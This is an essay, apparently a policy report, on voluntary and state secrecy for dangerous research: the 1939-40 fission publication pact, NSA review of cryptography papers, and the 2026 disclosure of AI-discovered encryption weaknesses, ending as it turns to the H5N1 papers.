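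On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later known as Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too. Szilard told him that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if they decided on definite steps. He did not yet ask Joliot to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy.

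Szilard and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's group confirmed them with a different experiment. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but said he would abide by the majority's wish and arranged to ask the journal for a delay.

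The delay came too late to keep the neutrons secret, because Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had already announced them in the 18 March issue of *Nature*. Fermi thought nothing was left to protect. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

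On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish priority, but have the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

Many people agreed within days. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft offered support from Britain, where the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers on fission. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but he went along and drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. The organisers also brought in John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important physics paper in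 the United States before publication.

### Why the Paris group published

Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news service had told the American press in February about the Carnegie group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless and concerned delayed neutrons, which a few fission fragments emit seconds after fission. Joliot replied in his final cable that he had studied the question and favoured publishing now.

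Weart drew on later interviews and testimony to reconstruct the group's reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues wanted to develop nuclear power, and might have had trouble raising money if others published first. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Fermi's letter had given them good reason to expect him to publish.

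Joliot gave Szilard a narrower explanation on 19 April, writing that he agreed with a pact in principle but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. This explanation was partly convenient for him, since, as Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Joliot and Fermi both had a conflict of interest in wanting to publish their own discoveries. Still, it is the position of a player in an assurance game who doubts that the others will cooperate.

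Joliot's doubts may have come from overestimating the number of competing laboratories. Weart found that when the Paris group first looked for the neutrons, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. If the reward for publishing was a fifth of the harm Joliot expected from disclosure, and Columbia was the only other laboratory with the result, he needed to be at least 20% sure that it would stay silent to justify withholding. With the same reward, if he believed Fermi's letter and imagined nine other laboratories with the result, he needed to be about 84% sure of each. An earlier letter from Fermi supporting secrecy could have changed both the number of competitors Joliot expected and his trust in them.

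Columbia's decision to publish also rested on a mistake. Fermi and Szilard had left the matter to George Pegram, the head of the physics department. According to Szilard, Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. Pegram also did not know how many laboratories had agreed to the plan. He decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the *Physical Review* printed Columbia's papers on 15 April.

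A week later *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5. Weart writes that the French paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education about it, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office. On 29 April, German officials met secretly to discuss fission. The British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his own government.

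The French papers helped to start these programmes, but how long silence would have delayed them is less clear. Fission was discovered in Germany, and German physicists could have looked for the neutrons themselves. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another. Harteck later said he wrote his letter because German research lacked money, a motive that did not depend on any particular paper.

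### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to deal with secrecy, but the only answer he got, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper calculating that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. Albert Einstein warned in a letter, which an adviser forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. This was close to the kind of bluff that anyone paying scientists not to publish has to fear, although Szilard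 wanted money for the research and not for himself.

In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. That element, plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, partly by implying that an official system for withholding papers was coming.

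No such system was yet in operation when the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley in its 15 June issue. They had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They published because they had not connected their work with the fission problem, not because they wanted credit badly enough to risk helping Germany. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

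Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, closed this gap by working through the journals. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council. Around the beginning of June, Breit began writing to editors on his own initiative. His system worked as follows:

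1. An editor who doubted whether a paper was safe to print sent it to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the Council's wider committee on publications.
2. Breit usually circulated the paper to the five other members of his subcommittee on uranium, among them Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner.
3. The members advised whether to publish it, and Breit told the editor the result.
4. If they withheld the paper, a limited number of researchers could still read it.

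Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. In the 1975 interview *Gregory Breit*, he told Weart that he had described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. He also recalled that Szilard was left off the list of people consulted because of prejudice against him.

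Breit's committee changed who had to stay silent. Let $a_i$ be 1 if author $i$ withholds a paper and 0 if the author submits it, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the committee blocks it. For papers that would have reached the public through a journal, secrecy is

$$S = \min_i \,\max(a_i, e_i)$$

With the committee in place, either the author or the committee could keep a paper secret, so the committee could stop an author who was careless, ambitious or unaware of the danger. Secrecy still depended on the weakest route, however, because the committee could not stop an author from talking to a newspaper or publishing abroad. It also relied on editors to recognise a potentially dangerous paper, and an editor might have seen no more danger in McMillan and Abelson's work than they did themselves.

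Within a few weeks, according to Weart, the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research, although it let harmless papers through. Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and praised the scientists' complete cooperation. The papers the committee withheld included letters, submitted in January and March 1941, in which Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues reported element 94, now called plutonium.

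### Carbon and heavy water

The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was one candidate. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, was another, but very few plants produced it. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed extremely few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but he withheld it after Pegram asked him to.

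Weart suggested that this decision might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and their programme turned to heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how this left the programme dependent on Norwegian supplies, which Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted. On this account, the Germans would have seen their mistake if Fermi's figure had been published.

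One problem with this is that German scientists might have overlooked the figure even if it had been published. Ord says that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but that countries which could have used it seem not to have noticed. A published figure helps an adversary only if its scientists read it and trust it over their own measurements.

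*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) challenges the usual story that Walther Bothe's faulty experiment in 1941 misled the German programme into abandoning graphite. According to a summary by the journal publisher EPJ, both the American and the German teams were still using incorrect values for carbon in 1942. The Americans could make very pure graphite from petroleum coke, whereas German graphite came from coal and contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Abandoning graphite was therefore reasonable given the material the Germans had.

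Silence about carbon therefore probably did not decide the outcome, though it may have helped. A German team that trusted Fermi's figure would have known that purer graphite was worth the expense, and might have looked for a way to make it. Secrecy also misled Britain, an ally, whose scientists made their own incorrect measurement and dismissed graphite until the Americans told them about the error.

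### What the missing papers revealed

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and build a bomb. This account comes from Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The bookseller Ptak quotes a similar explanation from Igor Golovin, a biographer of the head of the Soviet programme. Golovin said that the lack of an American response to Flerov's discovery had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb.

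Flerov was right, but the missing papers alone were weak evidence of a bomb project. Most American physicists had gone into war work, such as radar, and Smyth says this cut the number of papers reaching Breit's committee almost to nothing. Suppose Flerov initially put the probability of an American bomb project at 20%, and nuclear papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if the project existed and a 30% chance if physicists had merely moved to other war work. Their disappearance should then have raised his estimate to about 43%. That would justify asking for an investigation, but hardly a commitment to build a bomb.

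Ord writes that the Soviets concluded in 1940, from the missing names of prominent scientists, that the United States must be working on a bomb. There was very little to find at that time. Even by November 1941, the American government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research. Silence meant to hide a few results may therefore have made the American effort look much larger than it was.

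It is unclear how much Flerov's letter changed, because Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work by the time the government recalled him from the front in 1943. Spies also supplied information he could not have deduced from missing articles, including the value of plutonium and that reactors could run on natural uranium.

Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious by letting more harmless papers through, but it could not have filled the journals with work that physicists were no longer doing. In any case, the silence was public knowledge. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice.

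### Voluntary silence and state control

Unlike the first attempt, the second succeeded, but by then the war had changed nearly everything that matters to a holder. The expected harm from helping Germany was greater and more immediate. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. War work was taking researchers away from ordinary careers, which reduced the reward for publishing. European governments at war had already closed off most of the laboratories outside the United States that Szilard had needed to persuade in 1939.

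The historian Alex Wellerstein describes a gradual change from individual self-censorship to censorship by the journals, then to government secrecy under civilians, and finally to military secrecy by 1943 (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). He writes in *Restricted Data* (2021), as quoted by Science for the People, that the scientists' efforts "morphed, surprisingly quickly," into government control of publication. The government put uranium research under a new defence research committee in June 1940, just as Breit was setting up his system, and Breit joined the uranium subcommittee that reported to it. Columbia signed its first contract with the defence committee in November.

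The state therefore had least to do with the secrecy of early 1940, when Szilard held back his reactor paper, Anderson his doctoral thesis, Fermi the carbon figure and Turner his paper on plutonium. No American official had ordered any of this, and the government had declined to act on some of it. Scientists also withheld the plutonium papers of 1941 voluntarily, but the government was already paying for related research, so that case is mixed. From 1942 the state would have stopped such papers anyway.

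So the voluntary effort added at most about two years of secrecy. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein argues that the self-censorship campaign also got physicists used to reviewing papers for security and led to lasting institutions of nuclear secrecy, although the people who set up the early system thought it would be temporary.

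### Testing the four predictions

The case most clearly supports the prediction that promises preserve a secret only if they reach everyone who holds it. In 1939 a widely supported agreement collapsed because Joliot's group in Paris did not trust it and Pegram did not know how many physicists had accepted it. In 1940 McMillan and Abelson published because nobody had made them see that their work was part of the secret. Joliot described almost exactly this condition in his letter of 19 April.

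It is less clear that the secret ended in 1939 because a holder had more to gain than to lose from publishing. Joliot may have been such a holder, since he hoped for funding and priority and believed a bomb was remote, which would have lowered his estimate of the harm. But he also said he agreed with the principle of a pact, as long as it covered every laboratory. If he would have joined such a pact, he had $h \ge p$ and published because he doubted that others would withhold their results. Nobody offered him one, so we cannot tell from the record which explanation is right.

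The prediction about numbers and rediscovery has some support. Two laboratories found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and the finding became public before they could agree to withhold it. Only Columbia had Fermi's carbon figure, and it kept the figure secret. Plutonium is a less clear case. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the idea in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, and Smyth mentions a British letter that December suggesting research on plutonium. Neither country published the idea, because both were at war, so $f$ in the formula for the length of a secret was close to zero and the public learned nothing. But the physicists had mainly wanted to keep the idea from Germany, so a German rediscovery did as much damage as a published paper would have.

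There is little evidence on whether money or deferred credit could compensate scientists for not publishing. Szilard told the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet established their reputations should not have to give up publication without compensation, and he proposed a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did not act on the proposal. The 1939 cable had offered Joliot a way to protect his priority, but he published anyway, which suggests that a dated manuscript did not outweigh his doubts about the others or his need to attract funding.

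At least some authors did receive the later credit that Breit had promised. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how Tate, after consulting the authors, sent 18 withheld letters and articles to be printed in the spring of 1946. Many of them appeared that April, including the two on plutonium, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. The authors had waited about five years with no contract guaranteeing publication. When Tate asked the physicist Richard Tolman for advice, Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author and there was no legal duty to consult anyone, but that it would be prudent to ask the army's declassification office before publishing.

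## Cryptography, from voluntary review to the AI findings of 2026

After the war, the United States kept tight control of nuclear research and treated cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, in much the same way. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, employed most of the country's experts and published almost nothing. In the 1970s university researchers began making their own discoveries, so the NSA had to deal with researchers it did not employ. It faced the same problem with AI companies in 2026.

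### A letter and two secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening. The following July, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose journal had printed the paper. He warned that sending cryptography research abroad could break arms export regulations. Meyer did not mention an employer, but a journalist found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

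The letter had no legal force, but it slowed some people down. The IEEE told authors they were responsible for obeying the regulations. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had offered to mail a memo on their new cipher to anyone who asked, but they stopped sending copies for several months. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig were due to speak at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman gave both talks.

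In April 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for a coding device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was for a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had designed in Seattle. The Invention Secrecy Act entitled the inventors to claim compensation, but Davida's university protested publicly instead, and the government withdrew his order in June. Nicolai's group also went to the press, and its order ended in October.

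Both orders lasted only a few months and drew far more attention to the inventions than a patent would have. The government's legal position was also weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers told the president's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the arms regulations to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas about cryptography.

### Review by consent

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's own general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed an experiment:

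1. The NSA would tell researchers which kinds of paper it wanted to see.
2. Authors could send it a manuscript before publication.
3. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any deletion or delay it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-member committee. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
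5. The author could publish anyway.

Davida dissented, arguing that restraints would drive people away from cryptography, spread to mathematics and computer science, and leave businesses with poorer protection for their data. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everybody else.

Breit's committee on nuclear papers had also been voluntary, but journal editors cooperated with it, so it could stop a paper whose author saw no danger. The NSA's system could not stop an author who never submitted a paper or who ignored the agency's advice. If five teams have the same result, and each independently has a 90% chance of submitting its paper and following the advice, the chance that the result stays secret is only about 59%.

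The NSA also found it hard to change an author's mind, because its reasons for objecting were often secret. If it said only that a paper was dangerous, the author had to trust an agency that benefited when foreign codes were weak. The appeals committee could have helped by examining the reasons in confidence, although each member would then have had to keep them secret too.

Some researchers submitted papers, and the agency seems to have rarely asked for changes. Others never took part, and use of the system appears to have faded during the 1980s. We can learn little from this about whether voluntary review can contain a dangerous finding, because perhaps few of the papers were dangerous.

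Offering money did not work either. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of a research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would want a say over what he published. A researcher who values the freedom to publish may prefer no grant to one with that condition.

By 1987 even the NSA seems to have recognised that some secrecy orders were pointless. That January the Patent Office, on the Army's advice, imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already presented at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

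### Merkle's paper

Merkle later joined Xerox, where he designed fast ciphers that ran as ordinary software. Xerox showed his paper on them to the NSA. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed.

By then, however, Merkle's paper had gone out for comment, and other people had copies. A reviewer passed one to John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned against government control of cryptography. In July 1989 Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes. Neither Xerox nor the government took Gilmore to court, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

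Xerox had a large $h$ because it risked offending an important customer. Gilmore sold nothing to the NSA and thought publication would do good, so his $h$ was close to zero or even negative. The NSA had obtained silence from Xerox, which had the most to lose, but had never approached Gilmore, who made the secret public. This fits the predictions that the holder with the lowest $h/p$ decides the outcome and that promises must reach every holder.

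To have any chance of success, the NSA would have had to trace every copy of the paper before making its request. If ten reviewers had copies and each had a 5% chance of passing theirs on, the paper would have had only about a 60% chance of staying secret, even if Xerox cooperated fully.

Publishing the paper may well have been the right decision. Merkle's ciphers offered better protection, and the NSA was likely concerned that foreigners would use them. But as Davida argued, the same ciphers could protect American banks and hospitals. The agency's position in 2026 was easier to defend, because the new findings were ways to break cryptography that people were already using.

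### Publishing the attack on HAWK

When Anthropic published its attack on the HAWK signature scheme in July 2026, nobody was relying on HAWK. It was a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards. HAWK's designers included Léo Ducas, a researcher in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

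Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and some companies. On 28 July it published the paper and demonstration code, and the competition's public mailing list received the news at the same time. The designers then withdrew HAWK, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

The early copies meant that more people knew the secret, but it had to last only a few weeks and a leak would have done little damage. Publication also helped defenders directly by stopping them from adopting a scheme that was weaker than it looked. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard. He added that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, since the world was already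 replacing its older cryptography.

In its July announcement, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected systems in use. It proposed that universities, governments and companies work out an answer together, which they had only a few months to do.

### The findings of the autumn

Anthropic and OpenAI have deliberately not disclosed when they made the discoveries they announced in December. The New York Times reported that Anthropic found a weakness in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November, according to a summary by the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026). The site classes the story as a rumour because it relies on unnamed sources.

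Private talks with the government had begun earlier, in the summer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, he writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

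Rumours were circulating online by the last weekend of November. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

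The NSA's notice described the discoveries as "a significant threat", while a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The statements are compatible if the danger is serious but not immediate, though readers had to infer this.

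On the day of the warning, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the NSA had been referring to their findings. They said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

The joint statement gave both companies public credit without releasing either method. It did not say who was first, so neither company had to publish details to avoid looking like the loser. Both companies therefore already had most of the credit that usually requires publishing, which lowered the remaining $p$. The statement also let each company see the other commit publicly, much as players in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment heard the same advice read aloud.

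Employees may have different incentives from their company. The warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets, so an employee who knew which systems were affected might profit by trading on the information or selling it. The company's share of the credit would not reduce that temptation.

### Counting the holders

At least nine organisations knew something about the discoveries or related work by early December:

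| Organisation | What it had learned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own findings |
| OpenAI | Its own findings |
| NSA | Reports from the companies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body | Reports of the companies' progress |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Enough to sign the joint official warning |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Enough to sign the joint official warning |
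| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | A briefing from the NSA |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A briefing, according to its chief executive |
| Google | Its own, lesser progress on related mathematics |

Only some of them are holders in the strict sense, since a person can be told that a weakness exists without being told how to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI each have at least their own methods, and the NSA may have both. Constantin reports that the British agency's chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid, so the agency evidently learned enough to judge it. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who said only that the company had been "briefed on something" important.

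If each holder has a 2% chance a year of leaking the method, three holders have a 78% chance of keeping it secret for four years. If all nine organisations had the method, the chance would fall to 48%.

The odds are worse if the 2% applies to each informed employee. With 20 such employees at each of the two companies, the secret would have a 4% chance of lasting four years. With five at each, the chance would be 45%. The real risks may be much lower, but the comparison shows why Anthropic and OpenAI might restrict access even among their own staff.

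Restricting access to the methods also protects them from theft. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the companies' work. A thief could do harm without publishing anything, so secrecy could fail without the public finding out.

### How soon others could find the weaknesses

If the New York Times has the dates right, the two discoveries were about a month apart. A single gap is very weak evidence about the rate of rediscovery. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, a one-month gap gives a 95% confidence interval from about one discovery every three years to nearly four a month.

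The month-long gap might also mislead in either direction. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers found the weaknesses separately. But "reproduced" could mean that OpenAI had heard there was a weakness to find, in which case the gap shows how fast a capable lab can follow a hint. If OpenAI knew nothing of Anthropic's result, two labs with similar models may have tried the same problem at about the same time. Neither case shows how long a lab with a weaker model would take.

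Before AI, secret discoveries in cryptography could take years to be rediscovered. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published an equivalent method in 1977 without knowing of his work. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a method of agreeing on keys in 1974, two years before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. By 1974, IBM also knew of a powerful way to analyse ciphers, which it kept secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered it and made it public around 1990.

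Those delays of roughly four, two and 16 years are a biased sample, because discoveries that nobody has made again are probably still secret. Even so, the shortest delay, roughly two years, is about 24 times as long as the gap reported in 2026.

The work on HAWK suggests that AI has made such research much more accessible. According to Anthropic, it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person supervising the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Green observed that the attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. If the withheld findings are similar, a competitor with a comparable model would not need rare expertise to reproduce them. But those findings may have been much harder to reach, and the companies have not disclosed what they cost.

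The companies said in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The remark serves their interests because it supports their case for continuing to test their models, but it is also true. The weakness has always existed, so anybody with the means to look for it could find it, in any country. The companies offered no evidence that a foreign lab had found it or was close to doing so.

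If a foreign lab finds the weaknesses, its government may keep them for spying. As with plutonium, an unpublished rediscovery could then do much of the harm that secrecy was meant to prevent. Whoever decides how long to rely on secrecy against rival states should therefore consider the rate of rediscovery, $r$, as well as the rate of publication, $rf$.

Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce $r$ to some extent because they also supply the tools. Both are strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Stanford could not have done this in 1977, because it did not supply the public with the means to do such research. But these safeguards don't apply to other developers' models, so a determined searcher can use the least restricted model that is capable enough.

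### The reported request to pause

The NSA may have wanted to slow the search itself. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came weeks earlier, before the public rumours. VandeHei also reported a request from the Trump administration, but wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

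On 8 December the NSA responded to these reports by saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so the request remains disputed. One possible reading is that the agency denied only slowing AI in general, which would be compatible with a request to limit one line of research.

A pause would limit how much there was to steal, and a small team would limit the number of people who could leak it. But researchers who stopped after finding one weakness would not learn whether the same approach threatened other systems, including the replacements. A pause at two or three American companies would also not stop anyone else.

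If the reports are right, the NSA intervened earlier in the research process than it had in the 1980s. The 1981 review system applied to finished manuscripts, which colleagues often already had. In 2026 the agency dealt with a few companies while their research was still under way, and those companies had incentives to cooperate that most professors lacked. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model is in much the same position as Xerox was, so its compliance is weak evidence that it agrees.

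The government could also do part of a trusted aggregator's job. With reports from both companies, officials could compare the findings and coordinate the announcement, which neither company could do alone without revealing something to a competitor. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could use the weaknesses against foreign targets while they remained secret, and might prefer a longer delay than the public would. Its public push for an early upgrade is some evidence against that, since the agency could not use these weaknesses to read systems that had switched.

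### The cryptographers' group

In late November cryptographers formed a possible alternative, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to assess new attacks and advise on disclosure. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutions and industry, and serve in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that a security engineer at Anthropic announced the group but said it was independent of the company. The group did not say on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

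The Cryptography Incident Review Group's first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concerned results that Anthropic had decided to publish. Anthropic had shared them with several members on 16 November, two weeks before the statement appeared. The results included a new theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind NIST's post-quantum standards. The group judged that using this attack against the standards themselves would take vastly more computing than earlier attacks that were already far out of reach. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they are withholding are unrelated.

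For findings that are safe to publish, this arrangement improves on the NSA's review of the 1980s. Unlike the NSA, the reviewers don't break foreign codes, and they can explain their reasoning in public. Their judgement also helped calm fears that the new standards had failed just as everybody was supposed to adopt them.

The group is less suited to keeping secrets. If all 21 members learned a method and each had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 35%. If only two or three members saw the details and reported a conclusion to the rest, the chance would fall to about 4% or 6%. But the group cannot stop someone who holds a method from publishing it, and it can advise only those who come to it.

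It also urges AI labs to report which systems resisted their attacks and how hard they tried to break them, which would help people choose sound replacements. But while a weakness remains secret, a full list of the systems that survived would show outsiders where to look, because the weak system would be missing from it. The labs could publish results for the new standards at once and hold back those for older systems until fewer people depended on them.

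### Why a delay can be enough

No software update can repair the mathematics behind a weak algorithm, but people can stop using it. The two companies' methods therefore need to stay secret only until the systems they threaten have switched to other algorithms. Governments and companies had begun switching years earlier because of quantum computers, and the NSA (2026) had announced further measures for national security systems about two months before its December warning.

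The main dates are:

| Systems | Target for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030 |

An executive order earlier in 2026 brought the federal deadline forward from 2035, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). If parties who would publish the method find it at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that it stays secret is 41% over the nine years to the end of 2035 and 67% over the four years to the end of 2030. The earlier deadline improves the odds because the secret has to last for less time, even if no holder becomes more discreet.

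Once an organisation and the systems it communicates with have switched, it no longer depends on the holders' silence to protect its new messages. Each switch therefore reduces the loss $H$ that a later disclosure would cause, even if some organisations are late.

For encrypted messages, however, the secret may have to outlast the switch. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, as Sabin reports. Upgrading a system does nothing for messages that somebody has already copied. If a system switches in $m$ years and its last vulnerable message must stay confidential for another $s$ years, the method has to stay secret for

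$$T = m + s$$

A hospital that switches in four years and sends records that must stay private for ten more needs 14 years of secrecy. At the same rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of that is 25%. By contrast, a system that uses cryptography only to check who is logging in needs little protection once it has switched, because forging an old login is usually useless.

Some equipment will miss any deadline because its cryptography is built in for its whole working life. Its owners can fix this only by buying new machines. Because the replacement algorithms could also have weaknesses, the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. The group still advises people to keep migrating.

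## Biology, from bird flu papers to managed access

Anthropic and OpenAI could announce their cryptographic findings without submitting anything to a journal. Most academic biologists depend on journal articles for their careers, and editors usually want enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work. A biologist who wants to withhold the dangerous part of a finding therefore has to persuade an editor to accept an incomplete paper. An editor can also refuse a paper that reveals too much, but the author can then try another journal.

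### Two flu papers and an advisory board

In 2011 two teams separately studied whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. According to *H5N1*, an anonymous online timeline of the dispute, Fouchier had described his work at a conference that September, and the press had reported it. The idea was therefore already public, and only the details could still be protected.

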